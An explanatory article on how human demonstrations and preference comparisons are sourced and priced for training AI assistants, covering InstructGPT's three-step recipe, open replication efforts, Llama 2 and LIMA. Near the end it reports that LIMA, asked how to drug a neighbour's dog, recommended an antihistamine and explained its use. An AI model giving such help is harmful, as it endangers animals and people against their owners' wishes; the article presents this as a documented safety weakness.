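# The cost and sourcing of human instruction and preference data for training AI assistants

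## What human data goes into training an assistant?

Human instruction and preference data are the written examples and recorded judgements that developers use to turn a general language model into an AI assistant such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict text, most of it from the internet, which is different from helping someone with a request. To help teach it to do this, people write requests and good answers to them, and say which of several machine-written answers they prefer. Developers can pay people for this work, recruit volunteers, or use another AI model instead, and this choice largely determines the cost.

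Most explanations of how human data is used to train an assistant go back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI made the default for its API customers in January 2022, ten months before it released ChatGPT. OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, its 2020 text-predicting model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in enough detail for others to copy it. Later assistants are trained in more stages and with very different proportions of data, but the terms for describing the process still come from InstructGPT.

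### Why a base model does not reliably follow instructions

A *base model* is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Given the beginning of a document, it produces a plausible continuation one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It treats an instruction the same way, so it may not answer a question, because many documents that open with a question never answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as a quiz sheet would. In a real case from the book, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling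 law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

GPT-3 behaved the same way. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options without picking one. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 does this because it predicts what would come next if the request were text on a random webpage.

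Even without the extra training, GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, and customers could get better answers by putting a few worked examples before their request. When annotators compared outputs side by side, they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with such examples 71% of the time. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the extra training as something that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it took less than 2% of the computing and data that went into the base model. That would explain how a modest amount of human writing could change so much, because it didn't have to teach the model French or programming. Lambert thinks this view holds only when the extra training is light, now that developers put far more computing into the later stages of training.

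### The three steps and what people supply at each

This invented *prompt* (the request given to the model) illustrates the whole process: "Write a two-sentence note asking my neighbour to keep her dog quiet at night." A base model might well respond with a list of other notes to write.

The first step is training on demonstrations. An *annotator*, a person who writes or judges answers, reads the prompt and writes a good reply: "Hi Anna, your dog has been barking after midnight this week and I'm struggling to sleep. Could you keep him indoors at night?" The prompt and this reply together form a *demonstration*. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of demonstrations, and the training usually counts only the tokens of the answer. After enough demonstrations, the model treats a request as something to answer.

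InstructGPT's training set for supervised fine-tuning had 12,725 prompts. OpenAI's contractors wrote 11,295 of them, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3 and there was not yet an instruction-following model to attract them. The total somewhat overstates how much the contractors wrote. For many items, a contractor wrote one general instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers then generated several training items from it by choosing different subsets of the examples.

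**Step 2: rankings.** The model from step 1 now produces several answers, say four, to the prompt about the dog. Answer A is polite and two sentences long; B is polite but five sentences long; C is two sentences long but threatens to call the police; D explains why dogs bark. An annotator ranks them A, B, C, D. This ranking can be split into *preference comparisons*, each a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so this one yields six. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which gave between six and 36 comparisons for each of the 33,207 prompts in the training set. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* points out that marks out of ten would be noisy because people's standards differ.

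These comparisons train a *reward model*, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. It is normally a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of a next token. For a single comparison, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

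Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred (the winner) and $y_l is the other answer (the loser). The reward model gives answer $y$ the score $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the logarithm is natural.

The formula comes from Bradley and Terry's 1952 statistical model, which assumes that every item has a hidden strength and beats a rival with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength. If the strengths are $e^{r_w}$ and $e^{r_l}$, the winner's share is $e^{r_w}/(e^{r_w} + e^{r_l})$, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_w}$ gives $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. So the loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the annotator's choice.

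If the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer C at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the probability $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69. Adding ten to every score would not change the loss, so OpenAI fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the human demonstrations averaged zero. OpenAI also averaged the loss over all the pairs from one prompt and processed those pairs together. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted (it fitted the quirks of the training pairs) after a single pass.

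**Step 3: prompts alone.** This step uses only prompts, with no new answers or rankings from people. The model receives the prompt about the dog, writes a note, and gets a score from the reward model. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The score also includes a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point in step 1. Without it, Hugging Face warns, the model can end up writing gibberish that scores well. Training an assistant to produce answers that score highly with a reward model built from human comparisons is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

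InstructGPT used 31,144 prompts for reinforcement learning. Customers wrote them for their own purposes, on a test page where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed.

| Step | What people supplied | Training prompts | From contractors | From customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts and written answers | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | Prompts and rankings of 4 to 9 answers | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
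| Reinforcement learning | Prompts | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

Developers can repeat steps 2 and 3, collecting new rankings of the improved model's answers. In OpenAI's tests, annotators liked the model better after training on demonstrations, and better still after training on comparisons.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains on the same comparisons with the same loss but computes an answer's score from the assistant itself. The score is how much more probable the assistant makes the answer, on a logarithmic scale, than a fixed reference model does, usually the model from step 1. Training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This saves computing and engineering, but someone still has to supply the comparisons.

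The quantities in the table date from 2022. Tülu 3, whose full recipe was published in late 2024, used about a million instruction examples, mostly machine-written, and about a million preference pairs. It then added a short round of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. According to Lambert, writing in late 2026, some developers train a separate specialist model for each skill and then combine them into one assistant. Supervised fine-tuning still comes first in these recipes.

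### Why judging usually takes less work than writing

The recipe relies on comparisons because, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is assumed to be easier than producing the right behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption and explains that "easier" can mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* illustrates the point with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different AI model. Most readers can pick a favourite, including readers who would struggle to write either. Similarly, the writer of the note about the dog has to find a tone and a wording, while a judge only has to notice that one version threatens to call the police.

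A judge can also recognise an answer that she couldn't write herself. Leike and colleagues argue that a system trained on demonstrations typically doesn't get far beyond the people who gave them, while a system trained on judgements has no such built-in limit. But a comparison carries less information than a demonstration. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of the answers may be wrong.

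The assumption that judging an answer takes less work than writing one has exceptions. With a yes-or-no question, checking the answer can take as much work as finding it, though Leike and colleagues think the advantage returns once the user also wants an explanation. InstructGPT's data also give reason for caution about how much work judging saves. Half of the human answers to contractor-written prompts were no longer than 18 tokens, roughly a sentence. An annotator in the ranking step read up to nine answers, rated each from 1 to 7, answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked them all. That could easily take longer than writing a sentence. Judging more clearly saves time per comparison, since ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons, but these overlap heavily (Ouyang and colleagues found them "very correlated") and are worth less than 36 judgements on separate prompts.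 For a long essay or a hard piece of code, the case for judging over writing looks much stronger.

### On-policy data

Comparisons can become outdated as the model changes, which is mostly not a problem for demonstrations. Models differ in their phrasing and typical mistakes, so a comparison between two answers that a model would never write may teach it little about the ones it does write. Comparisons between answers from the model in training, or a close relative of it, are called *on-policy data* ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model being trained). Strictly, the answers must come from the very latest version of the model, but Lambert explains that for preference data people generally mean the current family of models. InstructGPT's comparisons were on-policy in this looser sense. Most of the answers came from OpenAI's supervised models, and some came from models already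 trained with reinforcement learning.

A demonstration isn't tied to a particular model. Developers use demonstrations at the start, to train a base model, and each one shows an answer to imitate rather than comparing two of the model's own answers. Developers can therefore buy demonstrations once and reuse them on next year's base model, but to collect fresh comparisons they need a working model that produces answers while the annotators are under contract.

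How much on-policy data matters in practice is less settled than the common advice suggests, and Lambert concedes that the need for it "is not well documented". *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) used DPO throughout and varied only where the answers came from. It reports that on-policy comparisons help mostly on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended ones such as creative writing. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) finds that the kind of comparison a model needs changes during training, and notes that some teams already start with other models' answers and switch to their own later. If both results hold up, a project with little money could reuse existing comparisons for ordinary conversation and save its annotators' time for tasks where the model's own mistakes matter more.

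## Why was human data, and not code, the obstacle to open replication?

An *open replication* is an attempt to rebuild an assistant such as InstructGPT or ChatGPT with code, data and model weights that anyone can download. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had already published the InstructGPT recipe, and free software could carry it out. The main thing outsiders lacked was human data. Many people who wanted an open ChatGPT concluded that data was the hard part, and their reasoning is fairly sound if someone else supplies a good base model.

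### The argument in late 2022

In a December 2022 post on the blog of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, Nathan Lambert and three co-authors argued that human data, not code, was the obstacle to open replication. OpenAI had released the first code for RLHF on language models in 2019, and three newer libraries were in active development. TRL trained models with PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. TRLX, CarperAI's expanded version of TRL, could handle models with about 33 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). RL4LMs offered a choice of algorithms, which its developers had tested in up to 2,000 experiments.

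The authors counted one large preference dataset for a general language model, released by the AI company Anthropic, and a couple of smaller ones for single tasks such as summarising. Most reward models at the time needed about 50,000 labelled comparisons. The authors thought collecting these was cheap compared with hiring people to write good answers, but probably still cost more than academic labs could afford. Their view on affordability was an informed guess, because they gave neither a price nor a typical academic budget.

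They also slightly overstated how ready the code was. The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion parameters, and TRLX's developers were still working towards models of that size. A full-scale replication would have needed more engineering as well as more data, but the tools already existed for the smaller models that a university might train.

Others took a similar view over the following months. Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant, planned to follow InstructGPT's three steps, starting by collecting more than 50,000 human-written samples. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), which describes the resulting dataset, states that human feedback is expensive to create and often stays proprietary.

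In *Opening up ChatGPT*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) rated the openness of 15 alternatives to ChatGPT as of June 2023, using 13 features that included code, data, licences and documentation. Most projects shared their source code, but at best half shared the data for the human-feedback step. Liesenfeld and colleagues call the lack of this data a major performance bottleneck for smaller teams. Their ratings show that the data was scarcer than code, but they don't measure how well the assistants worked, so they can't establish how much the shortage hurt performance.

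### What the computing cost

Free data could help because fine-tuning didn't need a supercomputer. Ouyang and colleagues measure computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion calculations per second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 (about 0.13% of GPT-3's total), and training the final model with reinforcement learning took 60 (about 1.6%).

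Ouyang and colleagues add that data collection and all their training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did. So human data was a large expense for a lab that could download a base model for free but had to pay its own annotators, though not for OpenAI, which had already paid for the base model.

In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter compare the cost of fine-tuning a small modern model with the cost of annotation. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 10,000 school maths problems, which took about an hour on a graphics processor that rents for about $1.75 an hour. Their appendix gives the cost as $0.00001 per example, but $1.75 divided by 10,000 is $0.000175, 17.5 times the printed figure. For human annotation, they cite a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per example.

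| | Cost per example | Cost of 10,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, as printed | $0.00001 | $0.10 |
| Fine-tuning, recomputed | $0.000175 | $1.75 |
| Human annotation | $0.50 to $1.00 | $5,000 to $10,000 |

With the corrected figure, annotation costs roughly 2,900 to 5,700 times as much as fine-tuning, not 50,000 to 100,000 times. Researchers usually train a model more than once, but even a thousand runs of this size would cost $1,750, well below the price of the annotation.

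The example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the model is small, the answers are short, and Raghavendra and colleagues used LoRA, which saves computing by training only a small set of added parameters. They also left out reinforcement learning, which took about twelve times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning for InstructGPT.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) is a less extreme example. It fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 52,000 examples for less than $100. Human annotation of those examples would have cost $26,000 at $0.50 each. *Alpaca* instead used an AI model to write them for less than $500.

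### Why existing public datasets did not fill the gap

Researchers had large, free collections of instructions before ChatGPT. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, combined many existing research datasets for tasks such as answering questions or classifying text, and added a written instruction to each task.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether these collections could replace their own data. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and, for each, kept the version that scored best with their reward model. Annotators then compared these models' answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers with those of OpenAI's supervised model from step 1 of the recipe. A model's *win rate* is the share of such comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer.

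| GPT-3 after training on | Win rate against OpenAI's supervised model | How often annotators preferred InstructGPT to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLAN | 29.8% | 78% |
| T0 | 26.8% | 79% |
| The full InstructGPT recipe | 73.4% | – |

The two models trained on the public collections did worse than OpenAI's supervised model, even though the collections supplied about 80 times as many examples as that model had trained on. Both still did better than plain GPT-3, and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen introduction before each request.

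Ouyang and colleagues think the main problem with the public research datasets was their choice of tasks. These datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also suspect that the datasets had too little variety in their inputs.

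The test favored InstructGPT, which had trained on requests from the same service, though not from the same customers. Many of the judges had also produced its training data, but this probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because annotators who had produced none of that data showed similar preferences in OpenAI's other comparisons. The familiar prompts may explain more, but they were a real advantage that an outside lab couldn't easily copy, because a university didn't have OpenAI's stream of requests from paying customers.

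### Why the data stays closed

A contract may stop a company that has paid for human data from publishing it and saving others the expense. According to Lambert, the default terms of data vendors (companies that recruit annotators and sell their work) often prohibit the buyer from releasing the data, sometimes in the fine print. These terms don't always prevent publication. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes No Robots, a dataset that Hugging Face commissioned in the same way as the big labs and then published.

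Even where the contract allows a company to release the data, it has little commercial reason to help its competitors. Liesenfeld and colleagues argue that the human-feedback step was probably what most set ChatGPT apart. The training method is public, so a rival that also got the data would lack only the base model.

Preference comparisons may also be less useful to another developer, because the responses being compared didn't come from that developer's model. Many are out of date even for the company that publishes them. Meta, for example, collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages as the model improved. This mismatch can't explain why companies keep demonstrations private.

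If old preference data is of little use to competitors, its owner has little commercial reason to keep it secret. Contract terms and the lack of any reward for publishing seem like more likely reasons that it stays unpublished.

Little has changed since 2022. Lambert's textbook reports that, as of 2026, no open model has fully open human preference data released together with the methods used to collect it. The closest is HelpSteer, a series of human preference datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which used them for its open Nemotron models. The lecture says there are "very few" such models and gives HelpSteer as the best example. The two statements may differ only in whether HelpSteer counts as fully open.

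The collection methods matter because annotators work from detailed instructions about what makes one answer better than another. Without those instructions, another team can't extend the dataset consistently or check whether the finished model does what the annotators were supposed to reward. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, but the document later disappeared from its original location, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

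### Were base models the bigger problem?

The argument from December 2022 assumes a good base model, but open projects didn't have one at a practical size. *h2oGPT* (2023), a report on another open assistant, describes BLOOM as the largest fully open model in May 2023. With 176 billion parameters, BLOOM was too big to be practical, and it had been trained on too little text.

In February 2023, Meta released a family of models called LLaMA. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 at less than a tenth of the size. The licence ruled out commercial use, but researchers could now work with a strong base model on modest hardware.

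Taori and colleagues released Alpaca the following month. They had thought an academic lab would struggle mainly to get a strong base model and good instruction data. LLaMA provided the base model, and they generated the data with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the InstructGPT line. Alpaca's quick release after LLaMA suggests that the lack of a base model had held people back at least as much as the lack of data. However, OpenAI had used human feedback to train text-davinci-003, so Alpaca avoided the expense of new human data partly by relying on human work that OpenAI had already paid for.

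Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) go further in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, arguing that weak base models were the main problem. They fine-tuned models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on increasing amounts of ChatGPT's output, up to 150 million tokens. Adding more of this data did little or nothing to raise scores on tests of knowledge and coding, and sometimes lowered them. Larger base models did steadily better. The researchers concluded that open projects should focus on improving base models.

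This is good evidence against adding more of the same data, but weaker evidence about the effect of having none. The untuned models often failed to follow instructions, while the fine-tuned ones stayed on task. All the general-purpose data came from ChatGPT, so the experiment didn't test what new human data could have added. A narrow dataset also worked much better than a broad one. Training on 6,000 examples of one kind of factual question brought accuracy on such questions close to ChatGPT's.

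Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, come closest to separating the effect of the data from that of the base model. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on twelve datasets, one at a time, and then fine-tuned several base models of about 7 billion parameters on one fixed mixture of seven datasets. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, compared each model's answers to 805 open-ended prompts with those of text-davinci-003. The table shows selected results, with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and on school maths problems.

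| Base model | Fine-tuning data | Win rate (%) | MMLU (%) | School maths (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 13B | None | – | 42.3 | 14.5 |
| LLaMA 13B | Flan V2, a successor to FLAN | 3.2 | 50.6 | 20.0 |
| LLaMA 13B | Worked solutions to reasoning problems | 6.0 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| LLaMA 13B | Open Assistant, from volunteers | 58.1 | 43.3 | 15.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Fixed mixture | 23.5 | 34.8 | 16.0 |
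| OPT 6.7B | Fixed mixture | 25.9 | 32.6 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | Fixed mixture | 48.6 | 44.8 | 25.0 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's own | 83.6 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

On open-ended requests, the choice of training data made more difference than the choice of base model. Replacing Flan V2 with Open Assistant's data raised the win rate by 55 points, while switching from Pythia or OPT, which were available outside the big labs, to LLaMA raised it by 23 to 25 points.

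Knowledge depended mostly on the base model. Open Assistant's data raised LLaMA's MMLU score by one point, while switching from OPT to LLaMA added 12. The pattern is less clear for maths, since worked solutions nearly tripled LLaMA 13B's score. Still, no combination that Wang and colleagues tried came near ChatGPT on all three measures.

The 55 points probably overstate the effect of the data. GPT-4's verdicts had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in a model's answers. The answers in Flan V2 average 31 tokens and those in Open Assistant 213, so a model that had learned to write long answers had an advantage regardless of their quality. The two halves of the experiment also used models of different sizes.

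### How much was missing know-how?

A team can't learn from published code alone which settings work, or even which steps matter. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists three obstacles to replication: the cost of data, the lack of trustworthy evaluation, and the lack of tested reference implementations. It also mentions that text-davinci-003 was the only one of OpenAI's instruction-following models that had used PPO. Outsiders had learned this only recently, and some began to question how much reinforcement learning mattered, because the previous model already worked very well without it.

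In tests by Dubois and colleagues, PPO raised the win rate of a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B against text-davinci-003 from 44% to 55%. Other methods that had worked on simpler tasks did less well. This 11-point gain roughly indicates what a project in 2023 lost by stopping after supervised fine-tuning, whether it lacked comparisons or a working implementation. OpenAI seems to have gained more from preference training, since annotators preferred InstructGPT to OpenAI's supervised model 73.4% of the time, but the two evaluations used different opponents and prompts.

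Know-how is also hard to separate from data. A team needs comparisons to train on before it can tell whether its RLHF code works, and it needs further human judgements to evaluate the result. Those judgements can mislead. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the answers from Gudibande and colleagues' best imitation model as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, even though the model was much weaker on facts. A team relying on these ratings could easily have thought its model had caught up with ChatGPT.

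No experiment here varies data, base model and know-how together, so we can only roughly estimate how much each contributed to the difficulty. For ordinary conversation, Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that data mattered about twice as much as the base model, though the ratio is probably smaller after allowing for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. For general knowledge, the base model accounted for most of the gap. Know-how is the hardest to quantify, but the AlpacaFarm result suggests that it mattered less than either data or the base model for a team that already had demonstrations and LLaMA.

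These results also point to a shortage of good examples to imitate, rather than the shortage of preference comparisons that Lambert and co-authors emphasised in 2022. Better examples, many of them from AI models, produced most of the measured improvement in open assistants in 2023. Human preference data is still scarce in 2026, and Lambert reports that many new teams now use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. The shortage of human preference data was a serious obstacle to copying OpenAI's recipe exactly, but much less of one to building an assistant that behaved similarly.

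## How are written instructions and answers collected, and how many are needed?

A developer that commissions demonstrations has to find prompts, choose people who can answer them well, explain what a good answer is, and check the results. OpenAI and Meta have described how they did this for InstructGPT and Llama 2. Their accounts and later experiments suggest that a few thousand careful examples can teach a model to behave like an assistant, but that harder skills need more data or a different kind.

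### Finding prompts

The best source of prompts is what people already ask an assistant, but GPT-3's customers mostly sent it the start of a text to continue, such as an unfinished list of baby names. To get the first instructions, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to write three kinds of prompt:

- **Plain:** any task the contractor could think of, as long as the tasks varied enough.
- **Few-shot:** an instruction with several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets marked positive or negative. The researchers turned each of these into several training items.
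- **User-based:** a prompt for a use that someone had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. Another contractor first rewrote the applications as vague tasks, so that nobody could identify the applicants.

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on this material and offered it to customers in early 2021. Customers could send it plain instructions and get useful answers, so OpenAI could collect real requests for later versions. The company removed near-duplicates and personal information, and took no more than about 200 prompts from any one organisation, which kept a single customer's product from dominating the data.

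The median demonstration was 39 tokens for a customer's prompt, about twice the median for a contractor's prompt. Some of this gap probably comes from the few-shot format, where the right answer may be a single word, but contractors may also have invented simpler tasks than customers had.

### Choosing writers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers measured how often the candidates agreed with them. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven. Finally, they listed the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and a writing score of six, though the final choice was subjective.

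Meta's process for Llama 2, which Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *LLAMA 2*, had four tests:

| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking, including two written answers | 80% agreement with Meta, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers |
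| 3 | 31 questions on grading and ranking existing answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| 4 | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

Both companies selected workers partly for agreement with their own staff. This makes the data more consistent, but it also teaches the assistant one team's idea of a good answer. Neither company tested for professional knowledge, which matters much more in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that at Mercor, a data vendor that recruits professionals, an AI system now interviews applicants and adapts to their field, and staff then review the interview.

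### Guidelines, writing and review

Writers need to know which quality of an answer to prioritize when two conflict. OpenAI told contractors who were producing training data to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. Meta told its writers to put harmlessness first whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. In one of Meta's published demonstrations, the annotator politely refuses to write a brutal roast with swearing, which a writer following OpenAI's rule might well have supplied.

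At Meta, a team of content managers reviewed the written answers. They approved an answer only if it followed the prompt, fitted the earlier conversation, had no writing errors and broke none of the safety rules. They corrected small faults themselves. If an answer needed major changes, they rejected it and sent the writer feedback.

Lambert's co-presenter at a 2023 tutorial on RLHF recommended a cheaper review method, in which one annotator writes the answer and others check it by voting yes or no on whether it is good. Writers and checkers get the same instructions. The developer also mixes in answers whose correct verdict it already knows, to catch careless checkers. A majority vote is enough for a small dataset. For more than 1,000 answers, the tutorial recommends a statistical method that estimates each checker's reliability and weights their votes by it.

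Reviewers in 2026 also have to watch for machine-written text, which defeats the purpose of paying for human data and which tight deadlines can encourage. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. Data vendors sell human expertise, so they forbid their workers to use AI. But one retail specialist, whose time limit per task had fallen from eight hours to three and a half, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for help and then used another chatbot to make the text look human.

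### Llama 2's 27,540 annotations

Like many open projects, Meta started with public instruction data. Touvron and colleagues found that much of it lacked variety and quality, especially for conversation. They replaced millions of these examples with a smaller number from their own vendors and report that results "notably improved". They stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540.

The Llama 2 paper gives no scores for its comparison of Meta's data with public data, and the two differed in style and subject as well as quality, so it's hard to know what caused the improvement. The paper also reports that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance, but it names no vendors and gives no figures. A buyer could sensibly order a small batch from each vendor and train on it before signing a large contract.

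Touvron and colleagues then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. More demonstrations from the same writers would probably have taught the model little, so Meta moved its effort to preference comparisons and eventually collected more than a million. The 27,540 demonstrations were therefore enough for only the first stage of training.

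### LIMA's 1,000 examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) shared OpenAI's view that fine-tuning unlocks abilities a model already has, and put it to a more extreme test in *LIMA*. They proposed that fine-tuning mostly teaches the model which style and format to use, and called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a small number of examples should be enough.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were all written in the tone of a helpful assistant.

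| Source | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit writing prompts | 150 | 274 |
| An existing research dataset, lightly edited | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

Most of the work in LIMA was selecting existing answers. The researchers took top answers with a score of at least ten from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and dropped those that were too short, too long, or written in the first person. The 200 answers they wrote themselves make up about a tenth of the answer text. LIMA depended on hundreds of good answers that volunteers had already written and other users had rated, though people often cite it as evidence that human data can be cheap.

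Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answer the other 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples. Gudibande and colleagues found in a study of imitation models that crowdworkers can miss factual weaknesses in a confident answer.

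To test the effects of quality, variety and quantity, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of examples, usually 2,000 per set, and had ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point. The varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples made no difference, but this test only added more of the same material, so it doesn't rule out gains from new kinds of examples.

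Another of their experiments did find such a gain. The original 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and LIMA failed in 15 of 42 turns in conversation with the researchers. After they added 30 conversations and trained it again, it failed in one of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, since so few examples were enough to bring out the ability. The result also suggests that a small dataset has to cover every kind of behaviour the developer wants, because the original 1,000 examples hadn't been enough for conversation.

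LIMA was also weak on safety. With only 13 safety examples in its training data, it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial assistants and that careful examples take a lot of mental effort to write.

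### Does a small, clean set still suffice?

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the claim most clearly when the larger dataset is poor. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) selected a tenth of two AI-written datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. Models trained on that tenth beat models trained on the full datasets in head-to-head comparisons and on nearly all other tests. The full datasets evidently contained a lot of repetition and noise.

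The advantage of training on a selected subset shrinks when the full dataset is already good. *RAISE* (2025) tried several selection methods on the data from Tülu 3. No method that kept 1% of the examples matched training on all of them, and at 5% the best two were only marginally better than the full dataset. Cutting a noisy dataset doesn't always help either. For *IKS-Instruct* (2026), a dataset about Indian traditions of knowledge, neither growing to 20,000 noisy examples nor cutting to 7,130 cleaner ones raised the model's scores.

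The number of examples needed also depends on the task. *SFT-TA* (2025) trained models for the narrow task of finding themes in text, and most of the improvement came from the first 300 or so examples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, reports that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often enough to bring out a model's ability to work through a problem in steps.

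*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) reports that, on hard maths problems, adding training examples helped more than selecting them carefully. A model trained on 1,000 random examples scored 28.4%. Choosing 1,000 examples that resembled the test questions raised this to 33.6%, while doubling the number of examples to 2,000 added seven points. The selected set even had an unfair advantage, because the researchers used the test questions to build it.

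Small datasets can also look better than they are if the developer tests the model too early. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), repeating a small number of examples many times gave higher maths scores straight after supervised fine-tuning than using more varied data, but those scores were a poor predictor of the final result. For instance, training on the shortest examples improved scores quickly at first but left the model significantly worse after reinforcement learning. LIMA had no reinforcement learning stage, so its results can't show how small a dataset should be for a model that will go through one.

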